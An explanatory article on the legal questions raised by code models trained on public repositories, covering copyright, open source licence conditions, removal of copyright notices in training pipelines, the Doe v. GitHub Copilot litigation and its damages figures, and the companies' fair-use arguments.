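# Legal challenges to generative AI in software: copyright, open source licences and developer rights

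## Code models, open source licences and where copying happens

A code model is a language model trained on source code to write or complete programs. The best-known early example is GitHub Copilot, an assistant that GitHub and OpenAI built together. Code models' training data comes largely from public repositories, which are online stores of a project's source code, licence file and history. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts more open source software than any other service.

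Publishing code on GitHub does not put it in the public domain. Much of it carries an open source licence, which lets others use, change and share the code subject to stated terms. One of the most common terms is attribution. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), the appeal in a suit that programmers brought over Copilot, the Ninth Circuit defined attribution as a requirement that any copy or derivative of the code include a copy of the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice. Code models can output code without any of this. Whether that is unlawful depends on which act is at issue, and many acts take place between a programmer writing code and a model producing it.

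In an invented example, a programmer named Ines Varga writes ring_buffer.c, which implements a ring buffer, a fixed-size queue that overwrites its oldest entry when full. The comment at the top of the file contains a copyright notice with her name and the year, and a short tag for the MIT licence. The licence's full text is in a separate file, LICENSE, at the top of her repository.

### What copyright protects in a program

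Copyright law protects software as a literary work. Protection begins when the author creates the work, without registration or application, as Parolini (2025) explains in *Legal Matters in Research Software*. The European Union requires only that a program be its author's own intellectual creation, and the American threshold is about as low. So ring_buffer.c had a copyright owner from the moment Varga saved it, probably her employer if she wrote it for one.

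Copyright protects source code and object code equally. Object code is the binary that a compiler produces for the processor to run. The US statute defines a computer program as instructions that a computer uses "directly or indirectly", which covers both, and in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) the Third Circuit rejected the argument that code only a machine can read falls outside copyright. Compilers discard comments, though, so people who receive only the binary don't get Varga's notice unless somebody ships it alongside.

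Copyright protects only expression. The U.S. Code's *Subject matter of copyright* excludes any idea, procedure, process, system or method of operation, and the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, also excludes facts. Anyone may therefore build a ring buffer that behaves exactly as Varga's does. She owns her wording, and the way she ordered and divided the work where she had a real choice.

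Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect code when the idea behind it can be expressed in only a few ways, because protecting the code would amount to protecting the idea. For example, a C programmer who wants to step an index forward and wrap it round at the end of an array will write `i = (i + 1) % n` or something very close, so nobody owns that line. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), the Second Circuit thought the doctrine especially apt for software, because programmers who want efficient code converge on the same few solutions. A model that completes one line may therefore be producing something no one could own. The doctrine is unlikely to cover a hundred lines that match Varga's down to the comments, and courts have a separate test for how much similarity infringes.

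### What the licences require, and when

*Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (Herbold, Valerius and colleagues, 2024) sorts licences by how much they require of the next user. Permissive licences (MIT, BSD, Apache) require little beyond keeping the notices. Copyleft licences such as the GPL require anyone who distributes a derivative work to put it under the same licence, and under the GPL this typically applies to the whole work. Weaker copyleft licences, such as the LGPL and the MPL, limit this requirement to the modified parts.

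| Licence | What triggers the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Making a copy of the software or of a substantial portion of it | Include the copyright notice and the licence text |
| Apache 2.0 | Distributing copies or derivative works | Pass on the licence text and the contents of any NOTICE file; in source code, keep copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices; mark changed files as changed |
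| GPL version 3 | "Conveying" the program or a work based on it, which means enabling others to make or receive copies | Keep the notices, pass on the licence text, license the whole work under the GPL and make its source code available |

The key question for code models is which acts trigger a licence's conditions. The MIT condition attaches to "all copies or substantial portions of the Software" and does not mention distribution. Taken literally, it covers a copy on a trainer's own disk, although developers usually think about it only when they ship something. The GPL explicitly imposes no conditions on running or modifying a program privately, and it does not treat letting users interact with a program over a network as conveying it if they receive no copy. The Affero GPL, a variant, also requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to offer its users the source code.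 Under the ordinary GPL, a company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells access has therefore not conveyed the model, whatever the model contains. Publishing the weights for download or sending a user an answer that contains GPL code is different, because the recipient gets a copy.

Code with no licence is the least free in law, because the default is "all rights reserved". The public may read the code, but nobody has permission to reuse it. Such code is common. Parolini cites a 2015 GitHub count in which only 20% of repositories had a licence, and a 2020 analysis in which almost half of the most popular ones still had none. She concludes that anyone who reuses unlicensed code from the internet is infringing. That is the right starting point, but it is too broad for the United States, where fair use allows some unlicensed copying.

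### Copyright management information

American law also protects the notices, separately from the code. Section 1202 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* defines copyright management information (CMI) as certain facts "conveyed in connection with" copies of a work, including its title, the names of its author and copyright owner, the terms and conditions for its use, and identifying numbers, symbols or links that refer to any of these. Varga's opening comment supplies the names. The LICENSE file supplies the terms, if a court accepts that it is conveyed in connection with the neighbouring code file. The short licence tag looks like an identifying symbol.

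Section 1202(b) forbids three things without the owner's authority: intentionally removing or altering copyright management information (CMI), distributing CMI knowing that somebody has removed or altered it, and distributing copies of works knowing that their CMI has been removed or altered. Losing a notice by accident is not enough. In all three cases, the person must also know, or in a civil suit have reasonable grounds to know, that the act will induce, enable, facilitate or conceal an infringement.

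### From repository to training set

Varga's file is first copied when somebody clones her repository, which copies every file, and normally the whole history, to another machine. The comment and the LICENSE file are copied along with the code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI collected code for Codex, the model family behind Copilot. In May 2020 it drew on 54 million public GitHub repositories, which yielded 179 GB of unique Python files. OpenAI then filtered out machine-generated files, files with overlong lines and files with little alphanumeric text, which left 159 GB. The paper lists no filter for licences.

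Other developers start from a ready-made dataset. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes The Stack v2 as the industry standard. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains how the dataset was built for BigCode, an open research collaboration, from the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit that preserves public source code. The builders took the latest commit on each repository's main branch. The archive therefore holds one copy of Varga's file, the dataset builders hold another, and anyone who trains on the dataset makes a third. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes generative AI as a supply chain because one organisation may assemble the data, a second train the model, a third adapt it and a fourth sell the service. The party that copied the file is therefore not always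 the party with the product.

Some newer training sets include a repository's Git history as well as its latest version, so each committed edit to a file adds another nearly identical copy. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) found that, in a random sample of 306 public repositories, the history of a typical one holds the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code. In 25 mature projects, the figure was 89.

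Few dispute that all this is copying in the legal sense. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a pre-publication report of May 2025, finds that the steps needed to assemble a dataset "clearly implicate the right of reproduction", and most commenters agreed or did not contest it. Deleting the files after training does not change this, but whether the copying is excused is a separate question.

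Some projects then sort the code by licence. Lozhkov and colleagues found no licence listed in GitHub's public activity data for 96.93% of repositories. For these, they ran a detection tool over every file likely to state a licence, such as LICENSE or a README, and applied the result to all files under the same path. They kept permissively licensed files and files with no licence, and left out commercial and copyleft ones. They excluded copyleft files because they were uncertain about that community's stance on training and because there was relatively little copyleft code. This choice is legally odd, since the GPL grants permission on conditions and an unlicensed file grants none. The first version of the dataset, *The Stack* (2022), had a different weakness. It counted a file as permissive if at least one repository containing it had a permissive licence, so a GPL file pasted into an MIT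 project could be included.

Notices are first lost at about this stage. Lozhkov and colleagues kept plain-text files only if their names contained "requirement" or were on a short list that included readme, notes and todo. LICENSE is not on the list, so the project uses a plain-text licence file for sorting but leaves it out of the training text. The project published the archive identifier of each source file, so an outsider can trace ring_buffer.c back to Varga, but the model does not train on those identifiers.

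Deduplication can cost her the comment too. Code on GitHub repeats itself enormously: Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenCoder*, found that nearly 75% of the files they had collected were exact duplicates. Removing those is simple. Near-duplicates need a measure of overlap, and the usual one is Jaccard similarity, computed over every run of five consecutive tokens (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) in each file:

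J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

that is, the runs two files share, divided by all the distinct runs in either. The Stack v2 treats two files as duplicates at about 0.7 and keeps one file from each group. Suppose Varga's file has 1,000 tokens, 30 of them in the opening comment, and another project has copied it without the comment. Her file contains 996 five-token runs and the stripped copy contains 966, all of which are also in hers. If no run repeats, the similarity is 966/996, or 0.97, far above the threshold. Only one of the two survives. Lozhkov and colleagues gave priority to files from repositories with more stars and forks, with the latest commit date as a tiebreaker, so if the other project is the popular one, Varga's notice disappears from the dataset although nobody set out to delete it.

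Some developers deliberately delete copyright notices from their training data. Huang and colleagues found these notices at the top of over 15% of code files and added a step to remove them, judging them repetitive, irrelevant to coding and possibly harmful to the model's performance. *Steel-LLM* (2025), a paper on a Chinese-centred language model, reports using an off-the-shelf cleaning tool with a built-in function for this. The Copyright Office notes in a footnote that removing text or metadata about a work's author or title during curation may implicate section 1202. It is hard to tell how common the practice is among the largest companies, because they don't disclose their training data or cleaning rules.

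### From training set to answer

Software then converts the file into tokens, each with an index number, because a neural network computes on numbers. Chen and colleagues added special tokens for runs of spaces, which are common in code, and so represented the same code with about 30% fewer tokens. The conversion is reversible in ordinary use, and the result is another copy of Varga's text in a different format. Lozhkov and colleagues began training with a window of about 4,000 tokens, so a longer file reached the model in pieces, and only the first piece included the comment at the top.

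Training consists of next-token prediction. For a file with tokens x₁ to x_T, the software computes the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so as to reduce

L = − Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t = 2 to T.

The adjustment for any one file is tiny, and training covers billions of tokens. The model learns to predict Varga's name, where it has survived, like any other text. Training also involves two more kinds of copy: developers move the dataset to fast storage, and the training software loads portions of it into memory in batches, once for each pass over the data. US law counts a copy only if it lasts for more than a "transitory duration". Courts have found that a program loaded into memory for a technician to inspect met that standard and that a buffer holding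 1.2 seconds of television did not, so whether training batches count may depend on the hardware and software. The Copyright Office suspects that this matters little, given all the other copies.

It is harder to say whether the finished weights are themselves a copy. If a model reproduces ring_buffer.c nearly word for word from a prompt that did not contain it, the weights must hold the expression in some form. Those who deny that the weights are a copy say that a model abstracts patterns and keeps no examples. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, pointed out to the Copyright Office that the image model Stable Diffusion occupies 4 GB, against some 80,000 GB of training images. At that size a model cannot hold all of its training data, but it could still hold some of it. Courts have reached different results. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge called the claim that the models were themselves infringing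 derivative works "nonsensical", in a case where the complaint did not allege that they could output the plaintiffs' books. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the judge let a claim about the model itself go forward because the plaintiffs had alleged enough to suggest that protected elements remained inside it. The Copyright Office thinks that this difference in the allegations explains the two results, and that weights infringe only where they have retained substantial protected expression from the work at issue. On that view, the question has to be answered separately for each work, including Varga's file.

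In the last stage, a user asks for a ring buffer in C. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats. The result may be a generic ring buffer, or it may closely match Varga's file but lack her comment, either because the comment was missing from the training data or because the output starts below it. Many products now also retrieve material as they work. A coding agent may open Varga's repository, copy the file into its context and adapt it for the user. In that case, the weights need not have retained any of her code, and her notice can be left out of the user's project even though it was in the agent's context.

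### The questions the journey raises

Copying is the first legal question. Each clone, dataset, token file and stored batch potentially infringes the reproduction right, as does any output close enough to Varga's protected expression. The trainer needs a licence or a defence such as fair use. The merger doctrine and the rule that copyright does not protect ideas limit what she can claim in the output, but they help the trainer much less when the code is first collected, because whole files are copied.

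Whether a notice has been removed depends on the stage. Cloning a developer's repository copies her notices along with the code. A cleaning script that strips the comment containing her notice deliberately removes copyright management information, but liability also depends on whether the person running the script had reason to know that this would facilitate infringement. It is much less clear that anyone removes anything when the model answers a prompt, because it generates the output token by token and that output may never have contained a notice.

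Whether someone has breached a licence depends on its terms. Varga's MIT licence requires a notice on copies and substantial portions of her code. If she had chosen the GPL, its obligations would have begun only when someone conveyed a copy. A developer can sue for breach without claiming copyright infringement, as the *Doe* plaintiffs did. The complaint that reached the Ninth Circuit contained one claim under section 1202(b), two for breach of contract and none for copyright infringement. The licence may not matter, however, because anyone whose copying for training is fair use did not need Varga's permission and may argue that they never accepted her conditions.

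## The developers' case against training on their code

Open source developers charge no money for their code, but most licences attach conditions, and developers who object to code models see meeting those conditions as what users owe in return. The MIT licence requires users to keep a notice, and the GPL also requires them to share derivative works on the same terms. Authors Alliance's *Github Copilot Class Action Lawsuit* (2022), written the day after programmers sued over Copilot, describes this as reuse with "strings attached". On this view, a company that trains on the code and sells a tool that returns it without the notices has benefited from the code without meeting the conditions.

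The developers argue that publishing code does not waive its licence terms. GitHub offers thirteen licences to anyone who creates a repository. Two of them, Creative Commons Zero and the Unlicense, give up the author's rights, and the lawyers who sued over Copilot left code under those two out of their case. They accept that some public code is free of terms, but object that the companies treated code under the other eleven licences the same way.

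The objectors also say that projects lose more than credit. A programmer who finds a function by searching reaches its repository, where she sees the licence and may report a bug or send a fix. If Copilot gives her the same function, she may never learn that the project exists. Matthew Butterick, the lawyer and programmer who started the case, argued on the Joseph Saveri Law Firm's investigation page that this would draw attention away from repositories, issue trackers and mailing lists and so starve the communities around them. *The first LLM training data legal case?* quotes him as writing that Copilot "contributes nothing to our individual projects". He made his prediction about the communities when Copilot had been on general sale for about four months, and he had earlier written that he was not worried about its effects on open source.

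The lack of licence information also affects users and maintainers. Users who are willing to follow a licence cannot do so if they don't know it exists. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software projects and enforces their licences, wrote that Copilot "leaves copyleft compliance as an exercise for the user" (quoted in AI News, 2022). Maintainers have to decide whether to accept contributions of unknown origin. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) reports that one maintainer cited training on codebases with various licences as a source of legal ambiguity, and that the owner of the testing library jqwik called his ban on generative AI an "ethical decision". These are individual maintainers' reasons and don't show how common such bans are.

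### The complaint of November 2022

Butterick is a lawyer and font designer. According to Bloomberg Government, the San Francisco class-action lawyer Joseph Saveri emailed him in the summer of 2022 to ask whether a case against Copilot might be viable, and by September Butterick had reactivated his long-lapsed law licence. They filed suit on 3 November on behalf of two anonymous programmers, J. Doe 1 and J. Doe 2, and a week later on behalf of Does 3 and 4. The court consolidated the two cases, and a fifth programmer joined later. According to HackerNoon's *DOE v. Github (original complaint)*, Doe 1, of California, had published code under the MIT licence and version 3 of the GPL. Doe 3, of Idaho, used the Affero GPL, and Doe 4, of South Carolina, used two versions of the GPL.

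The defendants were GitHub, Microsoft and a group of OpenAI companies. Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2022), the second of the two filings, proposes a class of all US residents who owned a copyright in a work, offered it under one of the eleven licences and kept it in a public GitHub repository during the period at issue. Members did not have to show that Copilot had reproduced their code. The lawyers could define the class so broadly because all eleven licences, by their account, require attribution, a copyright notice and the text of the licence.

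The complaint contains twelve counts.

| Count | Claim | Against | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the statute that contains section 1202 | All | The defendants removed or falsified copyright management information and distributed code without it |
| 2 | Breach of the open source licences | All | Copilot's output lacks attribution, notices and licence text, and nobody offered Copilot's source code |
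| 3 | Interference with contracts | All | Copilot creates derivative works that compete with open source code |
| 4 | Fraud | GitHub | GitHub promised not to sell users' code or distribute it outside GitHub |
| 5 | False designation of origin, under US trademark law | GitHub, OpenAI | They passed off developers' code as Copilot's own |
| 6 | Unjust enrichment | GitHub, OpenAI | They profited from reselling code stripped of its notices |
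| 7 | Unfair competition | GitHub, OpenAI | The conduct in the other counts was also an unlawful business practice |
| 8 | Breach of GitHub's terms and privacy statement | GitHub | GitHub shared and sold users' personal data |
| 9 | California Consumer Privacy Act | GitHub, OpenAI | They used personal data without notice, an opt-out or any means of deletion |
| 10 | Negligence | GitHub, OpenAI | They handled personal data carelessly |
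| 11 | Civil conspiracy | All | The companies agreed on a common plan to do these things |
| 12 | Declaratory relief | All | The court should declare the conduct unlawful |

The first two counts contain the argument about price, and they lasted longest. The fraud count has a weakness that Kate Downing, an open source lawyer, pointed out in comments summarised by Desde Linux's *An open source lawyer gives her opinion on the complaint*. GitHub's terms of service define "GitHub" to include affiliates such as Microsoft, and they let the company use uploads to run and improve its service. It is debatable whether Copilot is part of that service, but GitHub's promise was narrower than the plaintiffs made it sound.

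In Count 1, the plaintiffs alleged that the companies removed notices when they incorporated the code into Copilot (the input theory) and that Copilot distributes code without notices (the output theory). The output theory became the centre of the case, and the Ninth Circuit rejected it in September 2026 after declining to consider the input theory.

### The examples of copied code

The plaintiffs' best early example is a JavaScript function called `isEven`, which should report whether a number is even. When they gave Codex the function's opening line, it completed the function and added three test lines, the last of which gave the expected result for −1 as "??" instead of "false". The same three lines appear in an exercise in Marijn Haverbeke's textbook *Eloquent JavaScript*, where the question marks are a blank for the student to fill in. The function itself matches Haverbeke's published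 solution apart from line breaks. A programmer solving the problem independently would be unlikely to write that placeholder, so this is good evidence that the model had memorised the text. Haverbeke's code is available under the MIT licence, and Codex supplied no notice.

Other examples are weaker. Given the same opening line, Copilot returned `return n % 2 === 0;`, which the plaintiffs traced to an online tutorial. Almost any JavaScript programmer would write that line, so the merger doctrine would probably leave it unprotected. Copilot's function for testing whether a number is prime matches one in the textbook *Think JavaScript* line for line. The plaintiffs pointed out that it inefficiently tries every possible divisor below the number when it could stop at the square root. But many beginners make that mistake independently, which makes copying from this book harder to infer.

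The plaintiffs also cited well-known code from the game *Quake III*, which is licensed under the GPL, and several examples that Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, had published of Copilot reproducing his work. None of the examples in the November filings came from the plaintiffs' own repositories. Because plaintiffs have to show that they are at risk themselves, the *First Amended Complaint* added four examples of their own code, two "essentially verbatim" and two in modified form. In one, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) described it, Copilot received Doe 5's first complete test and the name of the second, and offered to complete the second with an exact copy of the original. The prompt contained a good deal of Doe 5's code, so the example is strong evidence that the model retained the code but weaker evidence that an ordinary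 user would receive it.

The plaintiffs argued that Copilot omitted licence notices by design. Early versions sometimes produced licence text, and GitHub reported that Copilot had once suggested starting an empty file with the GPL, which it had seen more than 700,000 times in training. Copilot later stopped producing licence text regularly, and the plaintiffs alleged that the companies had altered it for that purpose. GitHub said that Copilot now required a minimum amount of content in a file before making suggestions, which explains the empty file but perhaps not every missing notice. The plaintiffs also conceded that the early notices were not always accurate, and a notice naming the wrong author would not satisfy any licence.

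The plaintiffs asserted, without explaining how, that the companies could have trained Copilot to supply the correct attribution and licence notices. ADTmag's *Class Action Against GitHub Copilot* (2022) reported that GitHub's response included a plan for a feature that would give a reference when a suggestion resembled public code. Such a feature can work by comparing the finished suggestion with an index of existing code, so the model does not need to store the source of each piece of code. This gives the objectors a practical answer for near-verbatim output, but not for output that draws on thousands of files and closely matches none of them.

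### Why the plaintiffs did not sue for infringement

Although the case is about copied code, the complaint does not claim copyright infringement. The companies pointed out this omission in their motion to dismiss, reproduced in HackerNoon's *DOE v. GITHUB*, noting that the plaintiffs had filled the complaint with alleged similarities. Butterick said on the day of filing that he would probably add parties and claims (Butterick, 2022), but according to the law firm BakerHostetler, the plaintiffs never added an infringement claim.

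The plaintiffs came closest to explaining why they did not claim copyright infringement when they answered Nat Friedman, GitHub's former chief executive, who had said that training on public data is fair use. They replied that no court had considered the question, which was true in 2022, and that fair use is a defence only to infringement, not to breach of contract or a violation of section 1202. They hoped that leaving infringement out would keep the companies' main defence out of the case.

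The law firm Skadden (2023) suggested that the plaintiffs could not easily call training an infringement because open source licences generally do not restrict use. This argument fits the GPL, which leaves private use free, better than it fits the MIT licence, whose notice condition applies to every copy.

Registration may also explain why the plaintiffs relied on section 1202 rather than claiming infringement, though they did not mention it. The owner of an American work must register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and can usually recover fixed statutory damages only if registration came before the infringement began. Most open source developers have little reason to register their code. An infringement class would have been limited to the few who had registered, whereas the statute does not require registration for claims under section 1202.

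Leaving out a copyright infringement claim caused problems for the plaintiffs. A claim under section 1202(b) still depends on a link to some infringement, so they argued that Copilot's users would infringe by copying licensed code without knowing it had terms. This ingenious argument works even if training is lawful, but it requires the output to be close enough to somebody's protected code to infringe. The omission also left the state-law claims vulnerable. Courthouse News reported that Judge Tigar, in the district court, dismissed several because they mainly concerned unauthorised reproduction, which federal copyright law governs exclusively. Downing observed that a case without a copyright claim was never going to be the one lawyers consult to judge the legal risk of machine learning.

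### The nine-billion-dollar estimate

News reports of the suit often gave its value as $9 billion. The figure is in the second complaint, and the multiplication is correct:

1,200,000 users × 3 violations × $2,500 = $9,000,000,000

The plaintiffs used the number of users Microsoft reported for June 2022 and assumed that each user had received exactly one unlawful output. They counted three violations per output because each lacks attribution, a copyright notice and licence terms. For each violation they applied the statutory minimum under section 1202, which is $2,500. The maximum is $25,000.

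Elsewhere in the complaint, the developers assumed that only 1% of users had received an unlawful output. That gives 12,000 outputs, 36,000 violations and between $90 million and $900 million in damages, which they called an extremely conservative estimate. The hundredfold difference from their other estimate comes entirely from the assumed share of users.

Counting three violations per output is also open to challenge, because Section 1202(b) prohibits certain acts and does not specify that each missing item is a separate violation. For Varga's ring buffer, a single line with the word "Copyright", the year and her name would supply both the attribution and the copyright notice. Counting one violation per output would divide every total by three.

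| Users with one unlawful output | Violations per output | Total at $2,500 | Total at $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million (all) | 3 | $9 billion | $90 billion |
| 1.2 million (all) | 1 | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| 12,000 (1%) | 3 | $90 million | $900 million |
| 12,000 (1%) | 1 | $30 million | $300 million |

The plaintiffs' 1% seems to be based on GitHub's finding that about 1% of suggestions may contain a passage longer than roughly 150 characters that matches the training data. But GitHub's figure is a share of suggestions, and the plaintiffs' is a share of users. If matches were independent, somebody who saw 100 suggestions would have a 63% chance of at least one match (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and somebody who saw 300 would have a chance of about 95%. If every match counts as a violation, GitHub's figure therefore makes the assumption behind the $9 billion more plausible than the 1% assumption.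 Many matches would not count, because the matching passage may be boilerplate that nobody owns. These calculations show the scale of the threat that the companies faced in 2022, but they are little guide to what a court would have awarded. Since the Ninth Circuit's ruling, only claims for breach of contract remain, and these carry no statutory minimum or other fixed sum.

### What the objectors want instead

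The objectors have the same complaint but want different remedies. Butterick and his colleagues asked for money and for an injunction requiring Copilot to include the missing information with its output. Butterick said the larger aim was to make AI "fair & ethical for everyone". In The Verge's *The lawsuit that could rewrite the rules of AI copyright*, the plaintiffs' lawyers said that letting Microsoft use others' code without attribution could kill the open source movement.

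Copyleft features less in the remedies the plaintiffs sought than in their rhetoric. They alleged that the companies had breached licences by failing to provide Copilot's source code, and in the contract count they asked for an order to comply with "all the terms" of every licence on the training code. Taken literally, for GPL code, that could require the companies to release Copilot's source code. But the product change specified in the plaintiffs' final list of demands concerns only notices, because the class covers eleven licences that all require attribution but do not all require sharing source code.

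The Software Freedom Conservancy had been working on concerns about Copilot for eighteen months when the developers sued. In June 2021 it had asked Microsoft and GitHub for the legal authorities behind their position and, according to the plaintiffs, received none. The day after the filing, its statement *On the filing of the Class Action Law Suit over GitHub's Copilot* (2022) called the problem "dire and important" but asked for a careful, community-oriented response. That request reflected principles the Conservancy had issued in 2015 with the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL. Under those principles, enforcers treat a lawsuit as a last resort and put compliance ahead of financial gain, so a class action seeking billions fits them poorly. The Conservancy had meanwhile urged developers to move their projects off GitHub, which they could do without going to court.

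The Free Software Foundation objected on broader grounds, calling Copilot "unacceptable and unjust" in July 2021 because using it required non-free software and because it did the user's computing on somebody else's servers. Adding Varga's name to the output would address neither objection. A fully free model, with its code and training data open to inspection, would come much closer to addressing them, but no plaintiff asked for one.

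### Developers who disagree

Many developers do not share these objections, and some who do still opposed the suit. In *Class action against GitHub Copilot*, Corbet (2022), the editor of the Linux news site LWN, doubted that the case would lead to good results, though he reported that some in the free software community had welcomed it. Box of Cables' *The GitHub Copilot Lawsuit Threatens Open Source and Human Progress* went further and argued that a win for the plaintiffs would do free software far more damage than Copilot had. Downing asked what the class members, as opposed to their lawyers, would gain if Copilot had to display licence information for every copyrighted suggestion.

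The disagreement is largely about whether stronger copyright helps open source. Copyleft needs copyright to enforce the duty to share, but programmers also depend on copyright's limits when they learn from other people's code or write their own version of an existing program. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed a brief in the appeal, and Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the outcome on its behalf as a win for internet users and programmers. He objected that the plaintiffs had tried to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability. A rule that charges at least $2,500 for each missing notice, as in the damages table, could also reach a volunteer who adapts a function and drops its header, if she had the knowledge that the statute requires. Two days later Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *US District Court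 Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, reported the opposite reaction to the ruling.

Surveys are a better guide to the views of ordinary developers than blog posts or lawsuits. *Developer Perspectives on Licensing and Copyright Issues Arising from Generative AI for Software Development* (2024), based on a survey and follow-up interviews, found no consensus about who should own AI-generated code or receive payment for it. Respondents tended to see using such code as similar to using any other existing code. That view can support either side, since programmers are expected to follow the licence when they copy code from a repository, but they also reuse short fragments every day without asking anyone.

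## The companies' case for training on public code

The companies' defence of code models starts from how programmers learn: largely by reading other people's code, without being expected to credit every file. In its brief to the Ninth Circuit, OpenAI (2025) compared Codex to a student who studies examples to write his own code, except that Codex studied millions of them. On this account, training extracts the statistical patterns that make code work, and the model contains no database of files. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who types the opening line of a function that calculates her remaining vacation days. Codex completes the function from learned patterns, and the result need not match any file in the training data.

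This is a fair description of most of what code models do, since a program that could only repeat stored files would fail as soon as a user asked for something new. The comparison with a student is weaker. The Copyright Office rejected it in its 2025 report, observing that a student may borrow a library's books but may not photocopy them all. That objection has less force for open source code, because the licence lets a student or a company take a complete copy for free. But a programmer who types out a hundred lines of Varga's ring buffer from memory can infringe copyright just as if she had pasted them.

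### OpenAI's early statements

In October 2019 the US Patent and Trademark Office asked the public whether existing law, including fair use, dealt adequately with AI systems that learn from copyrighted works. OpenAI replied in its *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence* that training was already fair use under the four statutory factors. It asked for an authoritative ruling to that effect, because the legal uncertainty was costly for developers.

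OpenAI reasoned that authors write for human readers, and that copyright protects the expression that reaches them. It called copying for training "non-expressive" because only software processes the copies, which communicate nothing to people, and argued that authors lose no readers when their work enters a training set. It relied on *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which the Second Circuit allowed Google to scan tens of millions of books without permission so that people could search them and see short snippets. OpenAI considered training even more transformative, because Google helps people find existing books and a model generates new material. It accepted that any one work adds very little to a model, but said that a rule against training on copyrighted works would exclude so many that the model's quality would suffer. It listed code completion among the benefits at stake.

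Developers can answer the Google comparison by pointing out that Google's snippets showed readers which book to look for, whereas a Copilot suggestion without a reference sends nobody to the repository, which is the loss Butterick complained about. OpenAI said little in 2019 about what models produce. It attributed near-copies to overfitting, a training fault in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning what they have in common, and said that authors could bring ordinary infringement suits over them. It noted that website owners who object to scraping might sue for breach of contract, the only kind of claim remaining in the Copilot case, but took no position on whether that remedy should apply to AI training.

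The 2021 Codex paper repeated the fair use position in a short passage on legal implications. It said that training on public internet data, including GitHub repositories, had "previously been identified" as fair use, and cited OpenAI's own 2019 comment. That comment was one company's submission to an agency that does not decide copyright cases, though a reader could easily have taken the passage for settled law.

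### How the companies explain copied output

The Codex paper also said that the model rarely produced code identical to its training data. When it did, according to the paper, the code consisted of common expressions that appeared "over and over again" in that data. The paper attributed this to the model's predictive weightings, not to retention of specific code. OpenAI relied on this passage in 2025. The `isEven` example fits this explanation badly. Its text may well have appeared many times, since many students may have copied the exercise into their repositories, but a textbook's question marks are not a common expression in JavaScript. The distinction between weighting and retention also matters little to an author when a suggestion repeats her file.

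In court, OpenAI argued that copying was so rare that the plaintiffs faced no real risk. The plaintiffs had obtained their examples by typing in their own code word for word, in one case 22 consecutive lines of it. OpenAI said anyone able to do that would already have the file and presumably its notice. But a user working on a copy whose header had been removed, like the popular duplicate of Varga's file, would not have the notice. OpenAI had a better point about GitHub's 1% figure for matching suggestions, which is an average over everyone's code. The plaintiffs' own complaint alleged that models reproduce code more often when it appears many times in the training data, so developers of obscure projects may face much less risk than the average suggests, and developers of popular ones much more. The district court nevertheless found the alleged risk sufficient at that early stage.

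The companies' later statements are consistent with this position. In a 2025 submission to the White House, quoted by TechSpot, OpenAI said that it trains its models "to not replicate works for consumption by the public". In the appeal, Microsoft argued that the complaint did not show the knowledge that section 1202(b) requires, and GitHub raised fair use as a further defence. GitHub is more cautious with its customers, warning in its current terms of service that output may resemble code in the training data and may be subject to other people's copyrights or open source licences.

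### What developers permit by publishing

The companies also argue that open source developers have invited this use. OpenAI told the court that programmers put code on GitHub so that others can use, modify and distribute it for free. Free software advocates treat the freedom to study a program as essential, so a company can argue that training on public code exercises that freedom. OpenAI added in a footnote that the licences do not claim to restrict anything that copyright law already allows, which would include training if it is fair use. When asked at a hearing whether training on the code violated the licences, the plaintiffs' own lawyer answered "perhaps it doesn't". Objectors usually reply that developers allowed others to use their code only under certain conditions.

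GitHub also has an argument that outside trainers lack, because everyone who uploads code to the site grants the company a licence through its terms of service, in addition to any open source licence on the project. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes earlier wording that let GitHub store and display content, analyse it on its servers, and make "incidental copies" where the service required them. The terms counted "improving the Service over time" as part of providing that service. Some defenders argue that the words about analysing and improving permit training. Developers can reply that they agreed to hosting, backups and a search index, not to a separate paid product that GitHub built with OpenAI. The phrase "incidental copies" favours the developers, but "improving the Service" is broad enough to leave real doubt.

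The version in force since 27 April 2026 removes most of that doubt for GitHub's own use. Users now expressly allow GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, to train AI models on their content without payment. They also waive their right of attribution against these companies, as far as the companies need this to use the licence. Where the law does not recognise the waiver, users grant a right to use the content without attribution. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) describes the new wording as making the licence explicit and clarifying that it covers AI. Developers may take the change as a sign that the old clause did not cover training, but companies also rewrite clauses simply to avoid disputes.

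The clause covers less than some of its defenders suppose. Applied to Varga's code, it works as follows.

| Use of Varga's code | Do the 2026 terms permit it? |
|---|---|
| GitHub trains Copilot on her public repository | Yes, even if she has opted out of training on her Copilot prompts |
| Microsoft trains its own models on that repository | Yes |
| OpenAI or another outside company trains on it | No; the company must rely on her open source licence or on fair use |
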